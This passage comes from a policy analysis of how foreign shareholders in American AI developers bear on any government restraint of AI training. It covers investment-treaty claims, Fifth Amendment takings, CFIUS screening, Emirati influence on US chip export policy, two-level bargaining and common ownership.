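Vattenfall, a state-owned foreign firm, thus got about 30% of what it had claimed. But German companies received about €1 billion under the same settlement without any investment treaty, and the German court's rulings had already obliged the government to pay some compensation, so it is unclear how much the arbitration added to Vattenfall's share. Germany had also formally extended the reactors' lives only months before closing some of them. An AI developer would have a comparable argument only if the government had given it a specific right to train larger models and then withdrawn that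 right.

Germany did not reopen either reactor during the nine-year dispute. It closed its last three nuclear plants in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of a gas shortage.

### American owners have a claim too

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". This also protects foreign owners. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for ships the US government had requisitioned during the First World War. A foreigner who sues for compensation in the federal claims court generally has to show that their own country allows American citizens to sue its government in its courts.

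When regulation stops short of seizure, American courts usually weigh the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): economic impact, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The treaty annexes copy this test closely, so a foreign investor that lost under American law would probably struggle before a tribunal as well.

The Supreme Court has allowed the government to stop a lawful business for national security reasons without paying compensation. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close so that miners and equipment could move to more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines. A government that stopped a training run but left the developer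 with its models and computers could rely on this case. If it seized the computers for its own use, it would probably have to pay.

Treaty investors have an advantage over American shareholders because they can bring a claim without the company. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a shareholder's challenge to the terms of the government's rescue of the insurer AIG, because the claim belonged to the company. An American fund with 1% of a developer would likewise normally have to leave the lawsuit to the developer, while a Singaporean fund could go to arbitration on its own, even if the developer had decided to cooperate with the government.

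### How much money is at stake?

Suppose that a limit on training cuts the value of a developer worth $1.75 trillion by 30%. The figures are only an illustration.

- All shareholders together lose 30% of $1.75 trillion, or $525 billion.
- A covered foreign investor with 1% loses $5.25 billion.

An award of $5.25 billion would be one of the largest ever made. In 2019, tribunals ordered Venezuela to pay the oil company ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion and Pakistan to pay a mining company about $5.8 billion, but both investors had lost entire projects. A 30% fall in value would rarely amount to expropriation. An investor that won on unfair treatment instead could recover only the loss the unfairness caused. For example, if the limit was lawful but the government unfairly refused to hear the investor's objections, the award might be a small part of $5.25 billion.

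The tribunal would also have to work out how much of the 30% fall came from the limit. AI shares can fall for many other reasons, and a limit on every developer would also save them money on chips and electricity. For an expropriation, the tribunal would use the market value just before the measure and ignore any earlier fall caused by news that the measure was coming, so months of public negotiation would not reduce the award.

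Most of the loss would fall on shareholders with no treaty claim. In this example, a holder the size of MGX, with 1.5%, would lose about $7.9 billion, and one the size of Amazon, with 14.6%, would lose about $77 billion. Even if investors covered by a treaty together owned 3%, their claims would come to at most $15.75 billion of the $525 billion loss.

By March 2012 the United States had won every investor-state case brought against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)* (2012). In 2024 a tribunal dismissed a claim against it for more than $15 billion by TC Energy, the Canadian company behind the cancelled Keystone XL oil pipeline. If government lawyers put the chance of losing the $5.25 billion claim at 5%, its expected cost would be about $260 million, before legal fees.

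### Would an award end the restraint?

A tribunal under the Singapore or Korea agreement cannot order the United States to lift a limit on training, even temporarily while a case is pending. It can award only money or the return of property, and the government may pay instead of returning the property. The United States could therefore keep the limit, as it promised a rival, and still honour its treaty with Singapore by paying GIC.

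Fear of a claim can still lead a government to change its plans or to compromise. In 2009, Vattenfall brought an earlier case against Germany, for about €1.4 billion, over environmental conditions on a coal plant in Hamburg. Under the settlement, the plant received a new permit with looser conditions on its use of river water. In 2013, New Zealand said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain-packaging law before bringing in its own. It passed its law in 2016, after Philip Morris lost its case against Australia.

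Governments are easiest to deter when a claim is large compared with their budget, the law is unclear and they were not fully committed to the policy. Only weak commitment is likely to matter much in Washington. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even a $5.25 billion award would be less than 0.1% of that. Officials who already disliked a limit could use the risk of a claim as an argument against it, but they would have many other arguments. A smaller home state would have more to fear from a large claim.

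The takings clause is the larger financial risk for the United States, because if a court found a taking, the government might have to compensate the developer for the whole loss, whoever owned its shares. In the example above, a 1% chance of paying $525 billion has the same expected cost as a 100% chance of losing to the covered foreign investor.

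## What can CFIUS screening do, and what can it not do?

A government can avoid some of the problems foreign shareholders might cause by screening who may invest. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, does this screening, and the president has the final say. CFIUS can keep a foreign fund out of a developer, let it in without a board seat or access to technical information, or ask the president to make it sell. But CFIUS reviews investments, not AI development, so it could not carry out a general limit on training.

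### Investments that CFIUS can review

CFIUS has power only over deals that involve a foreign person. The term covers foreign citizens, governments and companies, and any entity that one of them controls, so MGX could not avoid review by investing through a Delaware subsidiary. OpenAI is not a foreign person because SoftBank, which owns 13% of it, does not control it.

CFIUS's oldest authority covers deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or appointing its executives. A majority of the votes normally gives an investor control, but a large minority stake, board seats or a contract can too, and there is no fixed percentage threshold. An investor with 10% or less of the votes falls outside this part of the rules if it is purely passive. An investor that also had a veto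 over the budget, for example, would not be passive.

In 2018, Congress extended CFIUS's power to some investments that do not give control. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the change into effect. CFIUS can now review a stake of any size if it gives the investor one of three rights, the first two of which appear in FindLaw's copy of the regulation:

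- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone;
- a say in substantive decisions about the company's sensitive technology or data, beyond voting its shares.

This extension applies only to companies that deal with critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt, but none of the large foreign shareholders in American developers comes from those countries.

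Foreign governments often invest in American venture funds as limited partners, who supply money but do not manage it. In one example in the federal regulations (eCFR), a foreign limited partner sits on a fund's advisory board but does not control the fund. It also has no board seat, access to technical information or say in decisions at the company the fund invests in, so CFIUS cannot review its indirect stake. An Abu Dhabi investor could therefore own part of an AI developer in this way without CFIUS being able to review the investment.

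### When an investor must file

Most filings are voluntary. An investor must file in two situations, at least 30 days before it completes the deal.

One rule makes filing with CFIUS mandatory when a foreign investor acquires 25% or more of the votes in a company with critical technology, infrastructure or data, and a foreign government owns 49% or more of the investor. If a manager runs a fund, the 49% test applies to the manager's ownership, so MGX could not avoid the requirement by raising money from outside clients. CFIUS can waive the requirement for an investor that has cooperated with it before and shows that its government does not direct its investments, but it granted no such waivers in 2025.

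The other situation concerns critical technology, and has no minimum stake for investors who gain a board seat or one of the other two rights. Under eCFR, filing depends on whether the company would need US permission to export its critical technology to the investor. LexBlog explains that the test also covers some of the investor's own shareholders, so a fund cannot avoid it by buying through a company in a friendlier country. An investor that fails to file can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. For a stake in a frontier developer, the fine could reach tens of billions of dollars.

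### Are AI developers critical-technology companies?

CFIUS takes its definition of critical technology largely from export law. The definition includes weapons, items the United States controls for reasons such as national security or regional stability, and technologies the Commerce Department controls as "emerging and foundational". The status of AI models under this definition has therefore changed whenever Commerce has changed its export controls on them.

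In January 2025, under President Biden, Commerce issued a rule creating an export classification for the unpublished weights of the largest models. The rule gave regional stability as the reason, which brought the weights within CFIUS's definition. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the classification in place. Commerce removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the old rule "has never been enforced".

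Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic came in between. Mayer Brown notes that one of the two provisions he cited is the section of the 2018 export act on emerging and foundational technologies. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies refers to the same section, so Anthropic's models arguably made it a critical-technology company for the 18 days that the controls lasted. This is uncertain because Commerce normally creates such controls by publishing a rule, and the letter's legal basis was in doubt.

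Since November, training a large model has not by itself made a developer a critical-technology company. The leading developers probably come under the rules for smaller stakes anyway. SpaceX builds rockets, which American export law treats much like weapons. OpenAI designs AI chips with Broadcom, and the United States controls exports of advanced chip technology. Any developer with a popular chatbot very likely holds sensitive personal data, a category that includes identifiable health information collected on more than a million people within a year.

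The reason matters because personal data alone does not make filing mandatory for a small stake, whereas critical technology can, depending on the investor's country. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule requires licences to export advanced chips and related technology to a list of countries that includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore. An Emirati or Singaporean fund that took an observer seat at OpenAI would probably have to file because of the chip designs, but a Japanese investor such as SoftBank probably would not.

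### From filing to forced sale

An investor can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances, and the president has 15 days to decide. If a foreign government would gain control, CFIUS investigates unless officials conclude early on that the deal would not harm national security.

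These periods add up to 120 days, but the process often takes longer because parties can withdraw a notice and file again. CFIUS says in its annual report to Congress for 2025 that parties mostly do this after hearing that their deal poses a security risk, so that they have more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines on cases for more than 120 days in total.

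If CFIUS finds a risk, it first considers a mitigation agreement, which binds the parties to conditions so that the deal may go ahead. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who may prohibit it or order a sale. The law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

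CFIUS generally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misstated something important or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. But its power to review a deal that nobody filed never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video display maker it had bought five years earlier. CFIUS has also used this power against Gulf investment in AI. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7, the Saudi venture fund that later invested in Zhipu, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up.

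Forcing a sale can be slow when the owner resists. In August 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, the next administration negotiated, and the business changed hands only in January 2026, under a separate act of Congress. MGX bought 15% of it.

### Three invented stakes

Dispersed foreign ownership of a listed developer can grow without CFIUS review. If a Gulf sovereign fund bought 1% of Anthropic on the stock market, it would pay about $13 billion at the first day's closing price and get about 0.7% of the general votes. It would have no board seat and learn only what other shareholders learn, so CFIUS could not review or block the purchase. The same would be true if ten foreign funds bought 1% each, unless they had arranged to act together.

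A 5% stake in OpenAI would cost the fund about $43 billion at the company's last private valuation. If the stake came with a board observer seat, the fund would not control OpenAI, but the seat alone would let CFIUS review the deal, and OpenAI's chip designs would probably make filing mandatory. CFIUS would be most concerned about what the observer might learn. It could clear the investment on condition that the fund gave up the seat or that OpenAI kept technical papers from the observer. If the fund agreed in advance to take no special rights, it might not need to file.

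A state fund with 30% of the votes would almost certainly have to file, because it would exceed the 25% threshold. Whether it had control would depend on the other shareholders. In a company whose other shares were widely scattered, a 30% holder could often decide a vote. The founders' special share would prevent this at Anthropic, and is also why Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The fund would also need about 60% of the Class A shares to have 30% of the general votes. Assuming Class A is 72% of the equity, that is about 43% of the company and would cost around $560 billion.

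The 25% rule is therefore unlikely to apply to a foreign state fund's stake in Anthropic. The fund is more likely to come under review for requesting information or a board seat.

### The FTX shares and Cerebras

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for a stake in Anthropic in 2021 and still owned about 8% of the company after FTX collapsed. In March 2024, FTX agreed to sell about two-thirds of that stake to some two dozen buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, which paid about $500 million for roughly 3% of Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

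If that report is right, Anthropic, not CFIUS, excluded the Saudi money. The shares on sale carried no votes, and a 3% stake with no board seat or access to technical information would have been outside CFIUS's power, whether the buyer was Saudi or Emirati. Anthropic could influence the choice of buyers because its shares did not yet trade publicly. Since the November listing, it has had no practical way to keep a Saudi fund from buying its shares on Nasdaq.

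CFIUS had more influence over G42's investment in Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips. G42, one of MGX's two founders, agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and the two companies notified CFIUS. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. Cerebras had filed for a stock market listing six months earlier, and the review helped to delay that listing.

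G42 lost its votes in the change but remained Cerebras's main customer. It provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Cerebras's listing documents from that year. A customer that large can press for a great deal without votes. The case shows that CFIUS can get investors to give up formal rights, but not that it can deal with commercial dependence, which is the more likely source of foreign influence over AI developers. CFIUS does not review an ordinary supply contract or a developer's agreement to rent computers in Abu Dhabi, because neither is an investment in an American business.

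### How often does CFIUS intervene?

CFIUS dealt with 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices, according to Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The total was up from 325 in 2024 but well below the peak of 440 in 2022. The table shows what happened to the notices. The groups overlap because CFIUS investigated many of the deals that parties later withdrew, and a refiled notice counts twice.

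| Notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All notices | 207 |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and then refiled | 51 |
| Abandoned over security concerns or conditions | 7 |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |

CFIUS clears most deals without conditions, and the share of deals with conditions is still falling, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026). Investors who expect trouble may change their plans or never file, so this doesn't show that the system is lax.

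Emirati investors filed 61 notices with CFIUS from 2023 to 2025, one more than Japanese investors and second only to Chinese investors, who filed 87. Of the Emirati notices, 42 concerned finance, information and service companies, a category that includes software. Singaporean investors filed 43 notices, Saudi investors ten and Qatari investors five. The law requires CFIUS to keep individual filings confidential, so these figures do not show whether MGX or GIC filed with CFIUS about their stakes in Anthropic.

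CFIUS had 234 mitigation agreements to monitor in 2025 and made 40 site visits, about half as many as the year before. It disclosed no fines for 2025, but it can impose large ones. In 2024, it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, for breaking a mitigation agreement by failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

The Treasury is speeding up CFIUS screening for investors it trusts. Under a pilot of its Known Investor programme, which began in 2025, it collects detailed information about investors before they propose a deal. The full programme is expected to start in 2027 and vet frequent filers in advance, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026). In July 2026, the Treasury also published a risk matrix and tools for consulting officials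 before filing (Paul Weiss, *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, 2026).

Gulf and Singaporean state funds file so often that they are natural candidates for the fast track, if the Treasury admits them. Vetting an investor in advance makes sense when the main worry is who the investor is, for example whether it shares technology with China. Officials would learn little from this vetting about whether the investor would oppose a limit on training, because even a trustworthy fund can want the shares it holds to rise in value.

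### Britain and the European Union

British and European governments also screen purchases without regulating what developers do afterwards. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer, British or foreign, must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, pass 25%, 50% or 75%. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give material influence, normally within five years, whereas CFIUS has no time limit. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, in 2014, before the act existed. In the EU, national governments make the decisions, while the European Commission and other member states can comment. France reviews non-EU investors in sensitive companies at 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is listed. Those thresholds do not apply to ASML's 11% stake in Mistral because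 ASML is Dutch. In December 2025, the EU's institutions agreed on a revised regulation that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sectors, including AI. China's rules go further in at least one respect, since its officials used them to undo Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

### What screening adds to a promise of restraint

CFIUS is well suited to limiting what foreign shareholders learn. Its mitigation agreements can restrict technical information to approved people, limit contact between a company and its investor, and keep named facilities and operations in the United States. These terms could make it harder for a shareholder to obtain a model's weights and continue restrained work elsewhere. They could also reassure a rival government that a foreign fund had not received advance notice of large training runs.

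CFIUS cannot reopen a deal it has cleared merely because American policy has changed. Suppose that it cleared a Gulf fund's board seat at a developer in 2026, and the United States agreed to limit AI training in 2028. CFIUS could review the fund again if the fund bought control or gained new rights, but not if it simply kept its seat and lobbied against the limit. CFIUS also has an open-ended power to review unfiled deals, but that power does not cover small passive stakes, which were never within its jurisdiction.

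Even a forced sale would not restrain the developer. If the president made every foreign fund sell its Anthropic shares to Americans, Anthropic could still start its next training run the following day, and the new shareholders would have the same financial reasons as the old ones to want that.

#### Could a mitigation agreement limit training?

A mitigation agreement can last for years and bind the American company as well as its investor. Some agreements already affect how a company runs its business. CFIUS's examples from 2025 include guarantees of continued supply to the US government and consultation before certain business decisions.

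President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025, but President Trump allowed it that June after a new review. Under the resulting agreement, Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028, and the government received a golden share, which lets it veto specified company decisions. If officials can use an investment review to decide how much a steel company must invest, they could perhaps use one to limit the size of the models an AI company trains.

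CFIUS may legally impose conditions only to address a security risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction", and a dangerous training run would usually be just as dangerous if every shareholder were American. CFIUS could argue that the foreign money pays for the run. This argument has some force for an investor such as GIC, which led a $30 billion round, but it is weaker if American investors would have supplied the same money.

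CFIUS would also have less bargaining power over a developer than it had over Nippon Steel, which needed approval to buy a whole company. A developer that disliked a training cap could turn down the foreign fund and raise the money at home, or it could sell the fund shares that carry no special rights, a sale CFIUS could not review. The cap would then apply only to developers that had accepted it, and their competitors could overtake them. The cap might also end when the foreign investor sold its stake. CFIUS ended 23 mitigation agreements in 2025, according to Wiley.

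Current American policy discourages such long-lasting conditions. In his America First Investment Policy of February 2025, Trump called for mitigation agreements with concrete steps that companies can finish within a set time, rather than permanent duties. A later president could reverse this policy, but a rival government would also have to consider that possibility.

A mitigation agreement would give a rival state little evidence that a developer was limiting its training. The law lets CFIUS share confidential information with allied and partner governments when national security requires it. China is neither an ally nor a partner, so its officials would not normally be able to see the terms of a training cap CFIUS had negotiated or find out whether the developer had complied.

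## Do foreign owners make a government more or less willing to restrain a firm?

Foreign owners can make a government more or less willing to restrain a firm. A shareholder state that Washington needs for other reasons can ask Washington to restrain a developer less. But foreign shareholders can't vote in American elections, so American politicians have less reason to care about their losses than about those of Americans. For most foreign shareholders, the lack of a vote probably matters more than any influence they have with Washington. The UAE is the most likely exception, because it offers the United States money and military help and has already obtained looser rules on AI chips.

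### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. The leader's "win-set" is the set of deals that would win enough support at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train one model. China would accept any cap up to 10 units, and enough American politicians would accept any cap of 6 or more. The two governments can agree on anything from 6 to 10. If a foreign state that owns shares in the developer persuades some senators to insist on at least 9, the range shrinks to between 9 and 10. If they insist on at least 11, no deal is possible.

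A shareholder state that wants to stop a treaty doesn't have to persuade the president, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and 34 senators can block it. Putnam argues that an inducement is worth only what it adds to the chance of ratification, whatever its total value to the country. By that logic, a Gulf fund trying to stop a treaty would gain more from building a data centre in an undecided senator's state than from building a bigger one in a state where both senators had already decided. An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote, but a later president could drop it more easily.

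Foreign pressure works best on a divided government. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to free American oil prices, and Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam found that each government had a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were asking for but was too weak to get it alone. Gulf pressure against a limit on AI could decide the outcome in the same way if Washington were split. It would be much less likely to sway an administration united behind the limit.

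Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the deal approved at home. A rival that fears either will ask for more in return for its own promise, and it has a reason to exaggerate that fear. China, for example, could cite Abu Dhabi's shares in American developers to demand better terms even if it thought the shares harmless.

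### What Gulf governments offer Washington

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who also chairs MGX, told Trump about the pledge at the White House in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that year and later raised the figure to almost $1 trillion. Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East.

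The war with Iran has made the UAE even more useful to the United States. Axios' *Witkoff meets powerful UAE official amid crackdown on Iran* (2026) describes the UAE as the key partner in the American-led operation to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, met Tahnoon around the start of September to discuss Iran, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken to Tahnoon shortly before announcing new sanctions.

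A government with this much to offer can get its requests heard in Washington whether or not it owns part of an AI developer. There is little record of what it asks for. Hired lobbyists must register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, but a diplomat or visiting minister can make the same request in a private meeting without registering.

### The World Liberty stake

The best-known Emirati investment connected with the Trump administration is in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families helped to found. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, a firm associated with Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. Tahnoon's side agreed to pay half up front, of which as much as $187 million would have gone to the Trump family, according to *White House faces questions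 over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026).

Weiss (2026) reported in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* that the two men who signed for Tahnoon also hold senior posts at G42, which he chairs. In May 2025, MGX announced that it would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That month, the Trump administration agreed to supply the UAE with advanced AI chips, which the Biden administration had held back for fear that China would get them.

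World Liberty confirmed the sale but called any connection with the chips "100% false". It told Bruggeman and Brennan that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal. The White House counsel said the president takes no part in business deals that would bear on his constitutional duties, and a spokeswoman said his assets are in a trust his children manage. Trump said "I don't know about it" and added that his family was handling it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). G42 did not immediately answer Weiss's questions.

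The dispute has continued despite these replies. In February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether financial conflicts had influenced the chip decision. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reported that in October a shareholder in Circle, a rival issuer of digital dollars, sued Trump and World Liberty over the Emirati deals. World Liberty says it follows all American laws. In late November, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported continuing questions about the timing of the investment.

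### From access to policy

American chip policy did change in the UAE's favour. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for years for easier access to American technology, but earlier administrations had refused, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into an export category otherwise used mainly for close allies, so Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence.

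Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists G42 and Core42 as the approved Emirati companies. MGX is not among them, but Commerce promised to look favourably on licence applications that involve it. The department's reasons, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), include Emirati help in the war with Iran and over $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

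In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites reports that the administration overruled career officials who opposed the change and warned that the technology could reach China. She also cites a report that Tahnoon asked American officials for chips after investing in World Liberty. Kessler, the head of Commerce's export office, told Congress that he had not discussed export rules for the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), he did not say whether Lutnick had.

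The order of events does not show which Emirati inducement mattered most. If the World Liberty stake was meant to secure chips, they were slow to arrive. Commerce approved the first large sale only in November 2025, ten months after the investment, and Hancock reports that the first shipment arrived in May 2026. The November approval gave Saudi Arabia's Humain much the same as G42, although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a stake like Tahnoon's in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi investors have other business ties to the president's family.

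Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests the administration probably wanted to revive AI investment and reward support in the war, and that the Trump family's financial ties may also have helped. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, a critic of the deal, conceded to Bruggeman and Brennan that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, and that outsiders cannot know whether he would have.

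The July rule is still the best evidence that foreign owners could sway the home government. The UAE, a shareholder state, wanted an American AI security rule loosened and got its way, although officials reportedly warned against the change. But the UAE's published advantages were its investment across the whole economy and its help in a war, and it would have had both without owning shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX.

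The rule also concerned chips that the UAE wanted for itself. There is no public evidence that a Gulf government has asked Washington to spare a developer from a restriction, and MGX's stake in Anthropic did not prevent the June order.

Washington can also use the relationship as leverage. Just Security reports that Commerce approved the 2025 chip sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment promises. G42 and Core42 must also reapply to keep their approved status unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027. If the United States wanted the UAE to accept a limit on AI training, it could make acceptance a condition of renewal. Abu Dhabi would then have to weigh its access to chips against the value of its shares.

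### Losses that fall on foreigners

Suppose a limit on AI costs a developer's shareholders *L* in total, and foreigners own a fraction *f* of the shares. The loss to domestic shareholders is

domestic loss = (1 − *f*) × *L*.

If a limit cut 30% from OpenAI's last private valuation of $852 billion, shareholders would lose about $256 billion. SoftBank, which owns 13%, would bear $33 billion of that. Americans would bear at most the remaining $222 billion, because other foreign investors also own shares. An administration that valued the limit's security benefit at $240 billion would reject the limit if it counted every shareholder's losses, but accept it if it counted only Americans' losses.

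Taxes strengthen this effect. When American investors lose money on their shares, the Treasury usually collects less capital gains tax from them. It generally doesn't tax foreigners' gains on American shares, and sovereign funds are also exempt from tax on most of their investment income.

Arbitrators have long recognised that foreign investors are politically weak. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a case about a Spanish-owned waste site, the tribunal pointed out that foreign investors usually cannot vote for the governments whose decisions affect them. That weakness is one reason for investment treaties.

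The formula goes too far if it ignores foreign losses altogether, since a foreign government can make its losses felt by other means. Let *k* be the political weight of a dollar that foreigners lose, compared with a dollar that Americans lose. The political cost of the limit is then

(1 − *f*) × *L* + *k* × *f* × *L*.

Foreign ownership makes it easier for the government to restrain a firm when *k* is below 1 and harder when *k* is above 1. For GIC and SoftBank, *k* is probably below 1, unless Singapore or Japan made a diplomatic issue of the investors' losses. For the UAE, it could be above 1.

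Even if a government gives heavy weight to an influential foreign owner's losses, the weighted total of shareholder losses would not rise much, because the stakes are small. Suppose that MGX owns 3% of Anthropic and that Washington gives its losses five times the weight of American ones. If all other shareholders were American, the weighted total would be 12% higher than with no foreign owners (0.97 + 5 × 0.03 = 1.12). If a further 10% belonged to foreigners whose losses Washington ignored, the total would be only 2% higher (0.87 + 0.15 = 1.02). These weights are guesses, but they suggest that dispersed foreign ownership could leave a government's willingness to restrain a firm almost unchanged, even when one of the owners is very influential.

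### Who would lose at home?

American opposition to a limit is likely to be stronger than foreign opposition because Americans own more. The table shows what a 30% fall from the first day's closing price of $97.17 would cost some of Anthropic's shareholders. The rows overlap slightly because MGX bought some of its shares in the public offering.

| Holder | Shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | About 3.7 billion | $109 billion |
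| The seven founders | About 1.7 billion | $49 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering, of any nationality | 1.1 billion | $33 billion |
| MGX | At least 0.2 billion | At least $6 billion |
| All shareholders | About 13.3 billion | $388 billion |

Putnam expects those with the most at stake to have special influence over whether a deal is ratified. Here that means founders, employees and the large technology companies. An engineer with most of their savings in Anthropic shares has far more reason to write to a senator or give money to a campaign than someone whose pension fund owns a few. Employees may not all oppose a limit, though, since some joined out of worry about the dangers of AI.

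Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American election campaigns, but an American developer with foreign shareholders can still lobby, and Americans at the company can direct its political spending. A developer that used these means to oppose a government restriction would be protecting its foreign shareholders' money as well as its other shareholders'.

The 2026 listings gave ordinary savers a direct interest in the developers, but so far a small one. About six in ten American adults own shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts. Many of these funds track an index, and the main indices generally weight each company by the value of its freely traded shares. About 8% of Anthropic was sold to the public. That stake was worth about $110 billion at the first day's close, in an American stock market worth roughly $70 trillion. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that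 tracked the whole market this way would have about $160 in Anthropic and would lose less than $50 if its shares fell by 30%.

The same saver already had far more money in companies that supply or fund AI developers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google make up about a fifth of the S&P 500, so if a limit on training cut their shares by 10%, a saver with $100,000 in an index fund would lose about $2,000. Politicians who worry about pensions would therefore have worried about a limit even if no developer had gone public. Their concern about developers' own shares will grow as founders, employees and early investors sell to the public.

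### Owning shares in rivals

An investor that owns parts of competing developers may not want any of them to race. Economists call this common ownership. Suppose an investor owns a share *a* of one developer and a share *b* of its rival. If the first developer races ahead, it gains *G* and the rival loses *R*. The investor comes out ahead only if

*a* × *G* > *b* × *R*.

For example, if a developer spends an extra $30 billion on training a model and takes $50 billion of profit from its rival, it gains $20 billion. An investor who owns 2% of that developer alone gains $400 million. An investor who owns 2% of both companies gains $400 million on one stake and loses $1 billion on the other, a net loss of $600 million.

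The result changes if the new model mainly attracts new customers. If the first developer gains $40 billion and the rival loses only $10 billion, the investor who owns 2% of each company gains a net $600 million.

MGX owns shares in three rivals, so when one of them races, it has to weigh its gain there against its losses at the other two. Suppose Anthropic gains $20 billion by racing, while OpenAI loses $40 billion and SpaceX, through xAI, loses $10 billion. With 1.5% of Anthropic, MGX gains $300 million. If it owns 0.2% of SpaceX, it loses $20 million there. It would then prefer Anthropic not to race if it owned more than 0.7% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $6 billion. MGX has not disclosed how much of OpenAI or SpaceX it owns, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would prefer Anthropic to race.

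MGX also earns more from its data centres when developers train larger models. Part of the $30 billion that Anthropic spent on racing might return to MGX as rent, which gives it less reason to favour restraint.

The biggest common owners are American. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and all of its own Gemini models, so in the formula *a* is 100% and *b* is 13.4%. Racing Anthropic gives Google a net gain unless Anthropic loses about seven and a half times as much as Google gains from its own models.

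#### Did common ownership raise air fares?

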